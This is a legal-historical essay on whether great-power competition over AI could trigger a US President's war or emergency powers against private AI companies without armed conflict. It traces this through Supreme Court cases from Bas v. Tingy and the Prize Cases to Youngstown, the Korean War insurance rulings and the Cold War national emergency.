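# Can Technological Rivalry Between Great Powers Trigger a President's War Powers Without Armed Conflict?

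## What American law means by war, and the first undeclared wars

In American law, war is a condition that changes what the government may do to people and their property. Under the Constitution, Congress decides whether the country goes to war, and the President commands the forces that fight. War powers are the powers, constitutional or statutory, that a President may use only because the country is at war or under attack. Each has a trigger, a condition such as war, invasion or a declared emergency that must exist before the President may use it. Most disputes about these powers have begun with shooting. The competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence raises the questions of whether a rivalry without shooting could ever be a trigger and, if so, what a President could do to a private AI company without a new law from Congress.

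Officials already use the language of war for this competition. In a strategy memorandum to the Department of War's leadership on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, described AI's transformation of military affairs as "a race". That month he also promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that blocked progress, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana went further on 25 June 2026, when he argued for keeping American AI chips out of China. According to his office, he said that "when you're in a war", you don't hand your enemy your best weapons. In September Attorney General Todd Blanche said the country must not lose the AI race. According to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026), he promised action against Chinese people and companies that steal from American technology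 businesses. Prosecutors can already pursue that kind of theft in peacetime.

President Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, compared the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A commentary from the legal publisher CAFE took the comparison literally and asked whether the country was at war. It concluded that the country was not, because Congress had not declared war on China and the two countries were not fighting. The Manhattan Project ran in secret, with its costs hidden in War Department appropriations, but it ran during a war that Congress had declared.

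The difference between "war" in a senator's speech and "war" in a statute has practical consequences, for example for the owner of a large data center. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* (2014) lists more than 250 standby powers that a declaration of war, a state of war or a declared emergency can bring into effect. A declaration of war lets the President cut off all trade with the enemy and give the military priority on transport and communications networks. It also lets the President order factories to produce armaments and seize those that refuse.

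### Who may start a war

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, make rules about captures on land and water, and grant letters of marque and reprisal, which licensed private ships to attack a foreign country's shipping. J. Gregory Sidak, in *The Quasi War Cases*, describes how modern scholars rely on the marque clause to argue that Congress controls even small uses of force, except when an attack is sudden or imminent. Article II makes the President commander in chief but has no clause about starting a war.

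The draft that reached the Constitutional Convention on 6 August 1787 gave Congress the power to "make" war, and the delegates debated that wording on 17 August, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 56*. Charles Pinckney thought Congress would be too slow. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to replace "make" with "declare", which would leave the executive the power to repel sudden attacks. Roger Sherman preferred "make" because he feared "declare" narrowed Congress's power. But he agreed that the executive should be able to repel war and not to commence it, according to Madison's notes in the National Park Service's *War Powers of Congress*. Gerry was astonished that anyone in a republic would propose letting the executive alone declare war. The motion to change "make" to "declare" passed.

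The annotated Constitution in Justia's *Declaration of War* finds it more likely that the delegates made the change to leave the President free to meet a sudden attack and then run the war than to limit Congress to formally noting wars already under way. It is less clear how far ahead of an attack the exception reaches. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, points out that the earlier Articles of Confederation had let a state fight without permission when danger was too imminent to allow delay, so the delegates knew the idea of acting against an imminent attack. The exchange in Madison's notes concerns attacks, however, and a rival's growing strength is a different kind of danger. Thomas Jefferson took a narrow view of his power in 1801, after Tripoli declared war on the United States. He sent ships to protect American commerce but told Congress that he could not go beyond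 defense without its approval.

Congress has declared war eleven times, in five wars, most recently against Romania in June 1942. Since then it has passed authorizations for the use of force, which permit military action for specific purposes, and presidents have often acted without any authorization. Nearly every modern argument about war powers therefore concerns undeclared war, and the law on undeclared war starts with a small naval conflict in the 1790s.

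### Three kinds of trigger

American law distinguishes three conditions that people often confuse when they ask whether the country is "at war". The first is war as a constitutional fact, which means actual fighting, between nations or against an organized rebellion. Judges have looked for it when deciding what the President's command of the military allows. The second is whatever condition Congress names in a particular statute. Some statutes require a declared war, while others need only a state of war, an invasion or "hostilities", the undefined term that triggers the time limit in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The third is a national emergency, which the President can declare without any fighting, under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, in order to use specific powers that Congress has already granted.

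A situation can meet one of these conditions but not another. Supreme Court justices called the fighting between American and French ships from 1798 to 1800 a war. But a 1798 law let the President arrest the nationals of a hostile country only after he issued a public proclamation. President John Adams never issued one, so he could not use that power even though a war existed under the Constitution. Conversely, a declaration of war brings the statutes that depend on it into effect even if no fighting follows.

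A President can declare an emergency without a war or a statutory "time of war". Since 1977, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has let a President who declares an emergency over a foreign threat control transactions involving foreign interests. The older Trading with the Enemy Act also covers some purely domestic transactions, but Congress has barred new uses of it outside wartime. Court rulings have also created some uncertainty about what "war" means in a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have at times read the word alone to mean a formally declared war, and in two cases Congress then amended the law to clarify it.

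### The naval war with France

In the 1790s France was at war with Britain and angry that the United States had not come to its aid. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 4* (2024) recounts, the French government ordered the seizure of American merchant ships. Congress responded with a series of limited laws and never declared war. The laws ended the treaties with France and suspended trade. A law of May 1798 let the navy act against armed vessels that had preyed on American ships or were trying to. A July law extended this to any armed French vessel on the high seas and let the President commission private ships to join in.

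In a dispute over salvage, a payment for recovering property at sea, the Supreme Court considered whether all this amounted to war. On 31 March 1799 a French privateer, a private warship with a government commission, captured the American merchant ship Eliza. Three weeks later the American warship Ganges recaptured it. The rescuers could claim salvage, but two statutes set different rates. The act of June 1798 allowed one-eighth of the value of the ship and cargo. The act of March 1799 allowed one-half for a ship retaken from "the enemy" more than 96 hours after its capture, so the amount owed depended on whether France was an enemy.

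All four justices who gave opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bas v. Tingy* (1800) thought that the undeclared naval conflict with France was a war. Justice Bushrod Washington defined public war as "every contention by force, between two nations, in external matters", under the authority of their governments. He described two kinds, perfect and imperfect, and counted both as war because both were contentions by force. A perfect war follows a formal declaration and sets one whole nation against another, so that every member of one may attack any member of the other anywhere. An imperfect war is limited to certain places, persons and things, and those who fight it may go only as far as their special authority allows.

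Justice Samuel Chase reasoned that the law of nations regulates a general war, while domestic statutes fix the extent of a partial one. Congress had not authorized anyone to fight the French on land, capture unarmed French ships, or even take an armed ship lying in a French port, so no one had the authority to do so. On this view, the President has only those powers in an undeclared war that Congress grants by statute.

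Washington rested his conclusion on combat between American and French armed vessels, which were "combating on the high seas", each trying to subdue the other. Justice Alfred Moore pointed to bloodshed and confiscation, and Justice William Paterson to warships capturing warships. Washington also listed what Congress had done by March 1799, including steps that involved no violence: it had raised an army, stopped all dealings with France, dissolved the treaty, built warships and commissioned private ones. A lawyer who wanted to call the AI contest a war might point to parts of that list, since the United States now restricts chip exports to China and is racing to build military AI.

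The U.S. Court of Claims later gave the nonviolent items even less weight. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, the court reviewed the 1798 statutes and found only a near approach to war. It noted that England and Mexico had gone many years without diplomatic or commercial relations and without being at war, and that nations at peace had often carried out reprisals against each other. The judges also asked why Congress would have needed to authorize the seizure of French armed ships if a war with France already existed. The two decisions can be reconciled because the courts were deciding different questions. France was an enemy for the purpose of paying the crew of the Ganges, but the conflict was too small to cancel treaties and private contracts as a full war would have done.

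*Bas* left open what happens when a President goes past the limits Congress has set. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). One of the laws suspending trade with France let the navy stop American ships on the high seas and seize those sailing to a French port. The executive saw that traders would easily evade this rule, and the Secretary of the Navy instructed captains to watch for ships bound "to or from" French ports. On 2 December 1799, Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* on her way from Jérémie, a French port in the Caribbean, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. He suspected that she was an American ship with Danish papers, but she was Danish, and her owner sought damages.

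Chief Justice John Marshall thought the navy's version of the rule would make the law more effective. He also thought it "by no means clear" that the President, as commander in chief, would have lacked power to order such seizures had Congress kept silent. But Congress had specified which ships the navy could seize on the high seas, and by implication it had excluded the rest. Little could not have lawfully seized the Flying Fish on that voyage even if she had been American. Marshall admitted that he had first been inclined to excuse an officer who had obeyed orders, but his colleagues changed his mind. The Court held that the instructions could not legalize what would otherwise be a plain trespass, so Little had to pay damages.

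The decision is useful for the AI question because the government lost even though the fighting was real. A contention by force did not free the President from a statute that governed the same conduct, and the same problem arose when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. Even a declared war did not always give the President the authority he needed. In *Brown v. United States* (1814), a case from the War of 1812, the government tried to condemn a cargo of timber as enemy property based on the declaration alone. Marshall held that it needed a statute authorizing the condemnation.

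It is harder to say how much the French cases limit presidents in general. In *Talbot v. Seeman*, another of these cases, the Court wrote that the Constitution vests "the whole powers of war" in Congress, and Ruhl reads the group as giving Congress primary authority over both the start and the scope of war. That seems right, but in each case the justices were interpreting statutes Congress had passed, and none involved a President who fought without one.

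### The Prize Cases

Abraham Lincoln came much closer to that position. Congress was out of session when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861. Lincoln called out the militia, and on 19 April he proclaimed a blockade of the ports of the seceding states. On 27 April he extended it to Virginia and North Carolina. Over the following weeks the navy captured ships whose owners had no part in the fighting. The British barque Hiawatha was leaving Virginia with cotton and tobacco, and a Mexican schooner was carrying flour from New Orleans. The Amy Warwick, a brig with owners in Richmond, was bringing coffee from Rio de Janeiro, and her captain did not know there was a war. The navy took all of them before 13 July, when Congress passed a law authorizing the President to cut off trade with the rebelling states.

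The dates mattered because only a nation at war may blockade a coast and capture neutral ships that defy the blockade. If no war existed in May and June, the navy had taken the ships unlawfully. The lawyer for the Mexican owners argued that the Constitution distinguishes insurrection and invasion from war, and that the President had powers to deal with both but could not create a war by himself. Government counsel answered that war is a state of things that anyone can recognize from the armies in the field.

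The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the government in the *Prize Cases* (1863). Justice Robert Grier wrote for the majority that the President "has no power to initiate or declare a war". But if a foreign nation invades, he is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force", and the same holds if states organize a rebellion. Lincoln had to meet the war as it came, without waiting for Congress to give it a name. Grier cited the war with Mexico, in which American troops fought two battles before Congress recognized in May 1846 that a war existed.

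This holding concerned a rebellion on an enormous scale. The Confederates had declared independence, organized armies and begun hostilities, and they held territory with a boundary that Grier described as "marked by lines of bayonets". They had also expelled the federal courts, which mattered because Grier used a test from older English law that asked whether rebellion had closed the courts. Britain had already proclaimed its neutrality, which implied that both sides were belligerents.

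Grier also relied on statutes. Acts of 1795 and 1807 let the President use the militia and the armed forces against invasion and insurrection, and Congress had approved Lincoln's proclamations after the fact, which Grier said would cure any defect. Ruhl therefore reads the decision narrowly, as covering insurrection and invasion and as drawing on power that Congress had delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 5* (2024) finds support for the blockade in both the Constitution and the statutes, which is closer to Grier's opinion. The narrow reading is still right about the circumstances, because the President was responding to force in both of the situations Grier described.

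The Amy Warwick's fate depended on calling the conflict a war. The Court condemned her as "enemies' property" because her owners lived and did business in Richmond, without asking whether they supported the rebellion. In a war, it was enough that their property could help finance a hostile power.

A President who wanted to treat a technological contest as a war would naturally start with one passage in Grier's opinion. Grier wrote that whether the commander in chief has met armed resistance on such a scale that he must treat his opponents as belligerents "is a question to be decided by him", and that the courts must follow his decision. He also called the blockade proclamation conclusive evidence that a state of war existed, which, taken alone, would let a President prove that there was a war by acting as if there were one.

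The rest of the opinion makes this hard to believe. Grier left Lincoln to judge how serious the "armed hostile resistance" had become, and nobody in the courtroom disputed that there was such resistance. Grier also wrote that no name the President or Congress gave the conflict "could change the fact". He meant that calling the war an insurrection did not make it less of a war, but the same reasoning implies that calling a rivalry a war does not make it one. Courts may defer greatly to a President about the size of a fight, but the *Prize Cases* give him no authority to find one where there is only competition.

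Justice Samuel Nelson, joined by Chief Justice Roger Taney and two others, would have allowed the President less power. He accepted that there was a war "in a material sense", with armies and battles, but thought this did not make it a war in the legal sense. In a legal war, the government could take people's property because of where they lived, and Nelson thought only Congress could impose that on citizens. Until it did, Lincoln could use the whole army and navy against the people actually in rebellion, but he could not treat everyone else in those states as an enemy. Nelson also objected to any test based on the size of the force, asking "what numbers will constitute war and what numbers will not?" He rejected the argument from urgency because Congress could assemble within thirty days. In his view, the legal war began on 13 July 1861 and every earlier capture was void.

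The choice between Grier's view and Nelson's makes little difference for an AI race. Grier required armed force that the President had to answer, and Nelson also required an act of Congress. Building a better model or more data centers than a rival is neither. Nelson's worry about numbers still seems fairly sound, however, and it becomes pressing once a rivalry includes a small amount of force.

Even during the Civil War, the President's powers at home had limits. A military commission tried an Indiana man for plotting sabotage and rebellion, and the government defended the trial by arguing that a President's powers in wartime "must be without limit". The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in part because the federal courts in Indiana had been open the whole time.

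## The undeclared Korean War and the steel seizure of 1952

By April 1952 American forces had been fighting in Korea for almost two years without a declaration of war from Congress. In 1950 the United Nations had asked its members to help repel the attack on South Korea, and President Harry Truman had sent troops on his own authority. His administration called the conflict a "police action". Chief Justice Fred Vinson put American casualties at more than 108,000 in his dissent in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The armed forces had grown to over 3.5 million men, and Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the fighting began.

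Congress funded the Korean War and drafted men into the forces but never declared war. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs stated in February 1951 that Congress had not done so, according to the opinion in *Thomas v. Metropolitan Life Insurance*, one of many lawsuits over soldiers' life insurance. Korea is therefore a better test of a President's own power than the naval war with France, which Congress had authorized by statute.

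The steel dispute was about pay and prices. The steelworkers' contracts ran out on 31 December 1951, and their union planned to strike. Truman referred the matter to the Wage Stabilization Board, which administered wage controls, and the union postponed the strike. The board proposed a settlement that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

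In the order, Truman cited the combat in Korea, the troops stationed abroad to defend the Atlantic allies, and the steel needs of the Atomic Energy Commission, along with the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950. He informed Congress the next morning and wrote twelve days later that it could reject the seizure, but Congress took no action.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6–3. The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industrial supplies to defense, contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had found it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Its lawyers relied instead on inherent power, meaning power claimed directly from the Constitution without a statute. They argued in part that because Truman had used his constitutional powers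 to send troops to Korea, he could also seize the means of supplying them with steel.

### What the majority made of the war

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, dealt with the war in a single paragraph. The government had cited cases that allowed broad powers to commanders engaged in day-to-day fighting in a theater of war. Black accepted that "theater of war" might be "an expanding concept", but he denied that it allowed the commander in chief to take private property to stop labor disputes from halting production. He wrote that this was a job for lawmakers, not the military authorities.

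Black never decided whether Korea was a war, and his reasoning does not depend on the answer. He objected to the kind of power Truman claimed and to where Truman used it. A steel mill in Ohio was far from the fighting, as a data center in Virginia would be from any confrontation in the Pacific.

Justice Felix Frankfurter came closest to denying that the country was at war, because he treated a declaration as "the only constitutional way" to be at war. The government's lawyer had already disclaimed any reliance on the powers that flow from a declared war. Frankfurter looked for earlier seizures made outside wartime and reviewed the twelve that President Franklin Roosevelt had made before June 1943. Existing statutes supported three of them, and another six came after Congress declared war in December 1941. He thought the remaining three, all made between June and December 1941, were too few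 and isolated to establish a presidential power. He thus treated the fighting in Korea, where American soldiers were dying every week, as legally similar to the months before Pearl Harbor.

Frankfurter's phrase is hard to reconcile with *Bas v. Tingy*, in which the justices had called an undeclared naval conflict a war. It makes more sense as a remark about the full set of powers that a declaration of war brings. He thought the fighting was relevant, but that it showed at most that Congress might have been wise to give Truman more authority, and he wrote that "[t]he need for new legislation does not enact it."

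Justice William Douglas reached the same result through the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Only Congress can raise the money, so he thought only Congress could authorize the taking or approve it afterwards. In a footnote, he distinguished seizures that the military makes during wartime operations. His argument would apply to an AI company as easily as to a steel company, and perhaps with more force, given how much the largest AI companies are now worth.

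### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have made the most use of the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the gold standard for analyzing executive power, with an influence that runs from the Nixon era to the War on Terror. Jackson thought that a President's powers rise and fall with his relation to Congress, and he described three situations:

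1. When a President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, his authority is at its maximum. He has all of his own power plus everything that Congress can delegate.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he must rely on whatever the Constitution gives him directly. Jackson called this area a "zone of twilight", because both branches may hold authority there or the line between them may be unclear. If Congress does nothing, the President may in practice be able to act.
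3. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by finding that the Constitution puts the subject beyond the control of Congress.

Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its lowest ebb. Congress had provided procedures for the government to seize plants that failed to fill its compulsory orders, condemn property it needed, and delay strikes that endangered the whole economy, but Truman had used none of them.

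Jackson conceded, as Frankfurter had not, that a state of war "may in fact exist without a formal declaration". But he would not let the government rely on this point. He could imagine no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a President "vastly enlarge his mastery over the internal affairs of the country" by committing troops to "some foreign venture". Presidents already conducted foreign affairs largely unchecked, and often in secret. If sending troops abroad also gave them power over industry at home, they could themselves create the conditions that expanded their powers.

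Jackson then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the country was in a de facto war, and concluded that the commander in chief still could not seize the industries he thought the army needed. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to provide a navy, so Congress decides how to supply them. The Third Amendment supported this conclusion, because even in wartime the army may quarter soldiers in private houses only as the law prescribes. If the army needs a statute to do that, it is difficult to see how the President could seize the steel industry without one. Jackson would have allowed the President the widest latitude to command the nation's forces against the outside world, but not when he used that power at home over a lawful labor dispute.

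Jackson's warning applies even more strongly to a technological rivalry. Truman's lawyers could not make their argument until he had sent an army to Korea. If describing a technological race as a war were enough, a President could gain the powers Truman claimed without deploying troops.

Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark also voted against Truman, but neither ruled out broader presidential power in a graver emergency. Burton wrote that the situation was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and he left open what a President might do in such a catastrophe. He also noted that nobody had presented the seizure as a military command to a mobilized nation in a total war. Clark went further. He believed that the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in "grave and imperative" national emergencies, and that where Congress has set no procedure, the extent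 of that authority depends on how grave the emergency is. He voted against the seizure only because Congress had set procedures, relying on *Little v. Barreme*, where the Court had held a naval captain liable for following presidential instructions that went beyond a statute.

### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had ignored the state of the world. "These are extraordinary times," he wrote, describing a country that was fighting in Korea and preparing for a possible third world war. Congress had also paid for aid to Greece and Turkey and for the Marshall Plan in Western Europe. The Senate had approved the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and had recently approved security treaties in the Pacific. According to the government's brief, the Soviet Union had the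 largest air force in the world and ground forces much larger than those available to the United States and its partners.

After the Korean attack, Congress raised annual defense appropriations from an average of less than $13 billion to $48 billion for fiscal 1951 and $60 billion for fiscal 1952. Most of the increase was for guns, tanks, ships, planes and ammunition, all of which needed steel. Officials described what a strike would do in affidavits that the companies had not contradicted. Military products took 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition took 35 percent of another form of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore that the army was holding the line in Korea with ammunition and not with the lives of its troops.

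Vinson based his argument on the President's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, so he did not need to call any of this a war. Congress had passed laws to buy weapons and to control inflation. A strike would wreck the weapons program, and meeting the companies' price demands would wreck the effort to control inflation. Truman had therefore taken temporary possession of the mills to save both programs until Congress could act, and had promised to obey its decision. Vinson found no statute that prohibited the seizure, and he thought the majority had reduced the President to a "messenger-boy" who could only recommend action while the programs collapsed.

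Truman's seizure also had some historical precedent. Lincoln had seized the railroad and telegraph lines to Washington without a statute. In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt seized a California aircraft plant because of a strike, and his Attorney General, Robert Jackson, defended the seizure by citing the President's combined constitutional and statutory powers. In his 1952 concurrence, Jackson replied that the aircraft company had been under direct contract to the government and had all but consented to the seizure. He added that his earlier advocacy would not bind his judgment as a justice.

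Vinson's opinion is the most useful one in the case for a President who wants to treat an AI race as an emergency. Much of his evidence was about rivalry, such as the size of Soviet forces, alliances, and a military buildup to deter a war that had not started. A President today could cite Chinese spending on AI, American export controls, and congressional appropriations for military AI. The 1941 precedent even involved a single plant at a time when the country was not in combat.

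But Vinson limited his argument in ways that would weaken such a President's case. He stressed that all of the nation's basic steel production was about to stop, and he set aside the seizure of "even a single industrial plant" as a different question. He also defended the seizure as a way to preserve programs that Congress had already enacted, whereas taking over an AI company to train a stronger model, or to merge it with its competitors, would create a new program. Vinson's opinion got only three votes, even though the United States was fighting in Korea at the time.

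### Whether Korea was a war for other purposes

Many life insurance policies reduced or ruled out payment if the insured person died in military service in time of war, so judges elsewhere had to decide whether Korea was a war. Insurers argued that the country was at war, and the parents of dead soldiers had to argue that it was not.

Andrew Beley's mother insured his life in May 1945, and he died in action in Korea on 7 March 1951. Under the policy, the company owed only a return of premiums if he had served "in the time of war" without its permission. In *Beley v. Pennsylvania Mutual Life Insurance Co* (Stern, 1953), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had to decide whether the "present struggle in Korea" was a war within the meaning of the policy. The majority held that it was not, because "war" meant a war that Congress had declared under the Constitution, so his mother could recover.

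One of the two dissenters in *Beley v. Pennsylvania Mutual Life Insurance*, Bell (1953), asked in exasperation how anyone could say that a conflict with 128,000 American casualties was not a war. He thought the clause was about risk, and that a soldier's risk of death was the same whether or not Congress had declared war. He also pointed out that the policy excluded deaths in the course of "police duties". If Truman was right that Korea was a police action, the company might still owe nothing for an accidental death.

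Three months later a federal court in California agreed with Bell's approach. Stanley Weissman had died attacking enemy positions in Korea in August 1951. His insurer paid the basic $5,000 but refused a second $5,000 for accidental death, because the policy excluded anyone serving in the forces of a "country at war". Westover (1953), in *Weissman v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co*, ruled for the insurer. He held that "war" had its ordinary meaning unless the contract showed otherwise, and he doubted that most Americans would call Korea anything but a war. He added that if the conflict needed Congress's approval, Congress had given it by funding troops, ships and ammunition.

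Some judges did not want to decide whether a war existed. According to Time magazine, a judge in Indiana ordered an insurer to pay and complained that the company wanted him to rule that a state of war existed with a foreign power. In 1956 the Colorado Supreme Court similarly treated the existence of a war as a political question and would not find one without a declaration, according to Anderson's summary of the case in *Legal Notes*.

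Military courts were less hesitant to treat Korea as a war. The Court of Military Appeals held in *United States v. Bancroft* that Korea was a "time of war" for purposes of military law, and it repeated in *United States v. Sanders* that a time of war can exist without a formal declaration. This could determine whether a soldier faced trial, because the Uniform Code of Military Justice ordinarily gave the government two years to prosecute absence without leave but set no limit if the absence began in time of war. In *United States v. Ayers* (1954), a majority of the court applied the wartime rule.

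Chief Judge Robert Quinn, dissenting in *Ayers*, accepted that the fighting had produced the consequences of war in Korea, but denied that it had put the United States into a full-scale state of war. American policy had been to keep the conflict confined. He later wrote in *United States v. Shell* that Korea had not produced a "time of war" in the United States. On his view, the same conflict could be a war for a sentry near the front but not for a soldier who walked away from a base at home. That reasoning would seem to give even less support for treating an AI company in the United States as operating in wartime.

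The purpose of each rule explains much of this disagreement. Insurers exclude war because combat kills people, so Bell and Westover asked whether there was combat. That approach could also help a soldier's family, as in a Georgia case Bell described. The soldier died when an ammunition dump exploded in Germany on 19 August 1945, after the shooting had stopped but before the war had legally ended, and the court held that there was no longer a war for the purposes of the policy. Military law punishes some offenses more severely in wartime because they put an army in the field at greater risk, and this too depends more on the fighting than on the war's legal status. Similarly, a 1951 attorney general's opinion quoted in *Wilkinson v. Equitable Life Assurance* found Korea to be a war only "for the purpose of determining eligibility".

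The steel case was about who may take private property. The Constitution assigns that decision to Congress, even when soldiers are in real danger. Someone could therefore consistently hold that Korea counted as a war in a court-martial but gave Truman no power to seize the mills.

Purpose does not fully explain the rulings, since the Pennsylvania and California judges read very similar clauses and still disagreed. They differed over whether an ordinary insurance buyer would understand "war" in its legal sense, and perhaps also over whether a court should recognize a war that Congress had not declared. All of these cases involved armed conflict, so none of the judges had to consider whether a country could be "at war" with a rival it was not fighting. Those who found that Korea was a war relied on its battles and casualties, and that reasoning would not extend to a rivalry without fighting.

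### From Korea to a rivalry without fighting

Truman was fighting a real war, with more than 100,000 casualties and troops who needed ammunition, and the Court still held that he could not seize the steel mills on his own authority. Competition with China over AI involves no fighting, so these cases suggest that a president who cited it to claim similar power would have a weaker argument and should also lose.

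If I could choose the words freely, I would put that more strongly as an answer to a President who relies only on his position as commander in chief. The reason is in the case law.

Jackson assumed that the country was at war and still ruled against the seizure. Black did not consider how large the war was. Under either opinion, proving that an AI race is a kind of war would not be enough, because even a real war did not give the President the power to seize a domestic industry.

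The argument is weaker against a President who claims a general power to act in emergencies, because the decision relied heavily on what Congress had done. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, Congress considered letting the President seize plants to prevent dangerous strikes. The House rejected the idea by more than three to one. Frankfurter treated this vote as equivalent to a written prohibition and expressly declined to consider what Truman could have done if there had been no legislation. A President who took over an AI company could argue that Congress had never refused him that power, and that he was acting in Jackson's zone of twilight.

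That would improve his position, but perhaps not by much. Besides the 1947 vote, Jackson and Clark cited the procedures Congress had created for obtaining what the government needed, and Truman's failure to use them. A court would ask whether today's statutes on defense production and emergencies cover the subject in the same way. If they do, a President who ignored them would again fall into Jackson's category of weakest presidential power.

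The votes also leave more room for inherent power than the 6–3 result suggests. Clark and the three dissenters accepted that a President has some power to act without a statute in a grave enough emergency, and Burton and Frankfurter left the question open. Only Black, Douglas and Jackson clearly rejected that power. But Burton's examples of such emergencies were invasion, attack and total war, all of which involve force or its immediate threat. Clark's test is more promising for a President in an AI race because it depends on how grave the emergency is and does not mention force. Clark might have been open to a claim of inherent power if the government could show that losing the race by a few months would put the country's survival at risk, and if Congress had set no procedure of its own.

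Another reply is that steel was only a material for making weapons, whereas an advanced AI system might itself be the decisive weapon, so taking control of it would be closer to commanding the armed forces than to settling a strike. The difference is real, and the justices had no reason to consider it. Still, Jackson denied that the military may seize property without legal authority merely because it is essential to the armed forces. He also wrote that only Congress can provide the President with an army or navy to command. If an AI model is a weapon, that seems to be a reason for Congress to buy it or authorize its seizure.

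The best precedent for seizing property in an immediate danger is probably *United States v. Russell*, which Vinson quoted at length. Army quartermasters had seized three river steamers during the Civil War, and the Court upheld an award of compensation to the owner. It wrote that extreme necessity can justify taking private property during a war or when there is "immediate and impending public danger", and the second condition does not require a war. But Clark read the case as one of military necessity in a combat area. The Court also required that the emergency be shown to exist before a taking could be justified, so a forecast that China will have the better model next year would not qualify.

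## The Cold War as a standing national emergency, 1950 to 1978

For four decades after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons, missiles and spaceflight without openly fighting each other. That period is the closest match in American history for a long technological rivalry with China. For most of it, the United States was in a declared national emergency. Truman proclaimed the emergency because of the Korean War, and it stayed in force for 25 years after the fighting stopped.

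### Proclamation 2914

In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency* (1950), delivered on 15 December, Truman told Americans that the rulers of the Soviet Union had put them in great danger. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War that autumn and were driving American forces south. The next morning Truman signed Proclamation 2914, which gives as its grounds "recent events in Korea and elsewhere", the communist goal of world conquest, and the growing menace of communist aggression. It does not name China or the Soviet Union. It also lists freedoms that Americans would lose if communists conquered the world, including the rights to bargain collectively and to run their own businesses. Sixteen months later, Truman seized the steel mills during a labor dispute.

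Only one of these grounds refers to fighting. The others describe a rival's aims and growing strength, and a President could describe Chinese progress in AI in much the same way.

The proclamation had modest immediate effects. According to the New York Times' *President Proclaims a National Emergency* (1950), most of the powers it activated were nominal or concerned particular facilities that the government had built or leased. A few were important, such as the power to take back airfields and plants built during the Second World War. But Truman already had the most critical powers for mobilizing industry under the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on an emergency. The proclamation's appeals to farmers, workers and businessmen to make a "mighty production effort" created no legal duties.

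The armistice of July 1953 ended the fighting in Korea, but no President ended the emergency. Truman had already treated it as separate from earlier ones. When the peace treaty with Japan took effect in April 1952, he terminated the emergencies that Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941, but specified that this did not affect Proclamation 2914, which had declared the Korean emergency. In *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), the staff of the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency explained that people during the Cold War accepted an imminent threat of hostilities as part of everyday life, so "emergency" became the normal state of affairs.

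### A wartime law for peacetime emergencies

The emergency mattered most because of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress passed the act in October 1917, six months after entering the First World War, to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Congress ended many of its temporary war measures in 1921 but expressly kept this one, according to the notes in *Trading with the enemy Act*, published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Section 5(b) gave the President control over foreign exchange, gold exports and some transfers of credit.

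Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, during a run on the banks. In his inaugural address he said he would ask Congress for power to "wage a war against the emergency", power as great as he would have if a foreign enemy had invaded. He then used section 5(b) to close the banks, although the country was at peace and the drafters had intended the section only for wartime. On 9 March Congress approved what he had done and extended the section to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President". The House debated the bill for 38 minutes, with only one copy on the floor.

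Roosevelt had come close to treating a comparison with war as grounds for using war powers. For a few days he relied on a wartime statute to fight the Depression, with doubtful legal authority until Congress changed the law. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency thought later presidents had followed his example: in a crisis they used whatever statute was at hand, regardless of its original purpose, and expected Congress to approve afterwards. That habit is probably a better guide to what a President might do in an AI crisis than any theory of inherent power, though it still depends on finding a statute and on a willing Congress.

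By 1950 section 5(b) also covered nearly any transaction in property in which a foreign country or national had an interest. The Treasury used it to freeze Chinese and North Korean assets on 17 December 1950, the day after Truman's proclamation. American and Chinese soldiers were fighting at the time, but the restrictions on trade with China continued for almost two decades after the armistice, until Nixon eased them in 1971.

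In 1963 the Treasury issued similar regulations for Cuba, also under the emergency of 1950, when Cuba was still a friendly country. In 1968 President Johnson used section 5(b) to limit American companies' investments abroad. He wanted to reduce the outflow of dollars, which had little to do with communist aggression. The emergency declared during the Korean War had become a general source of authority over foreign economic policy.

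### Lawsuits over an old emergency

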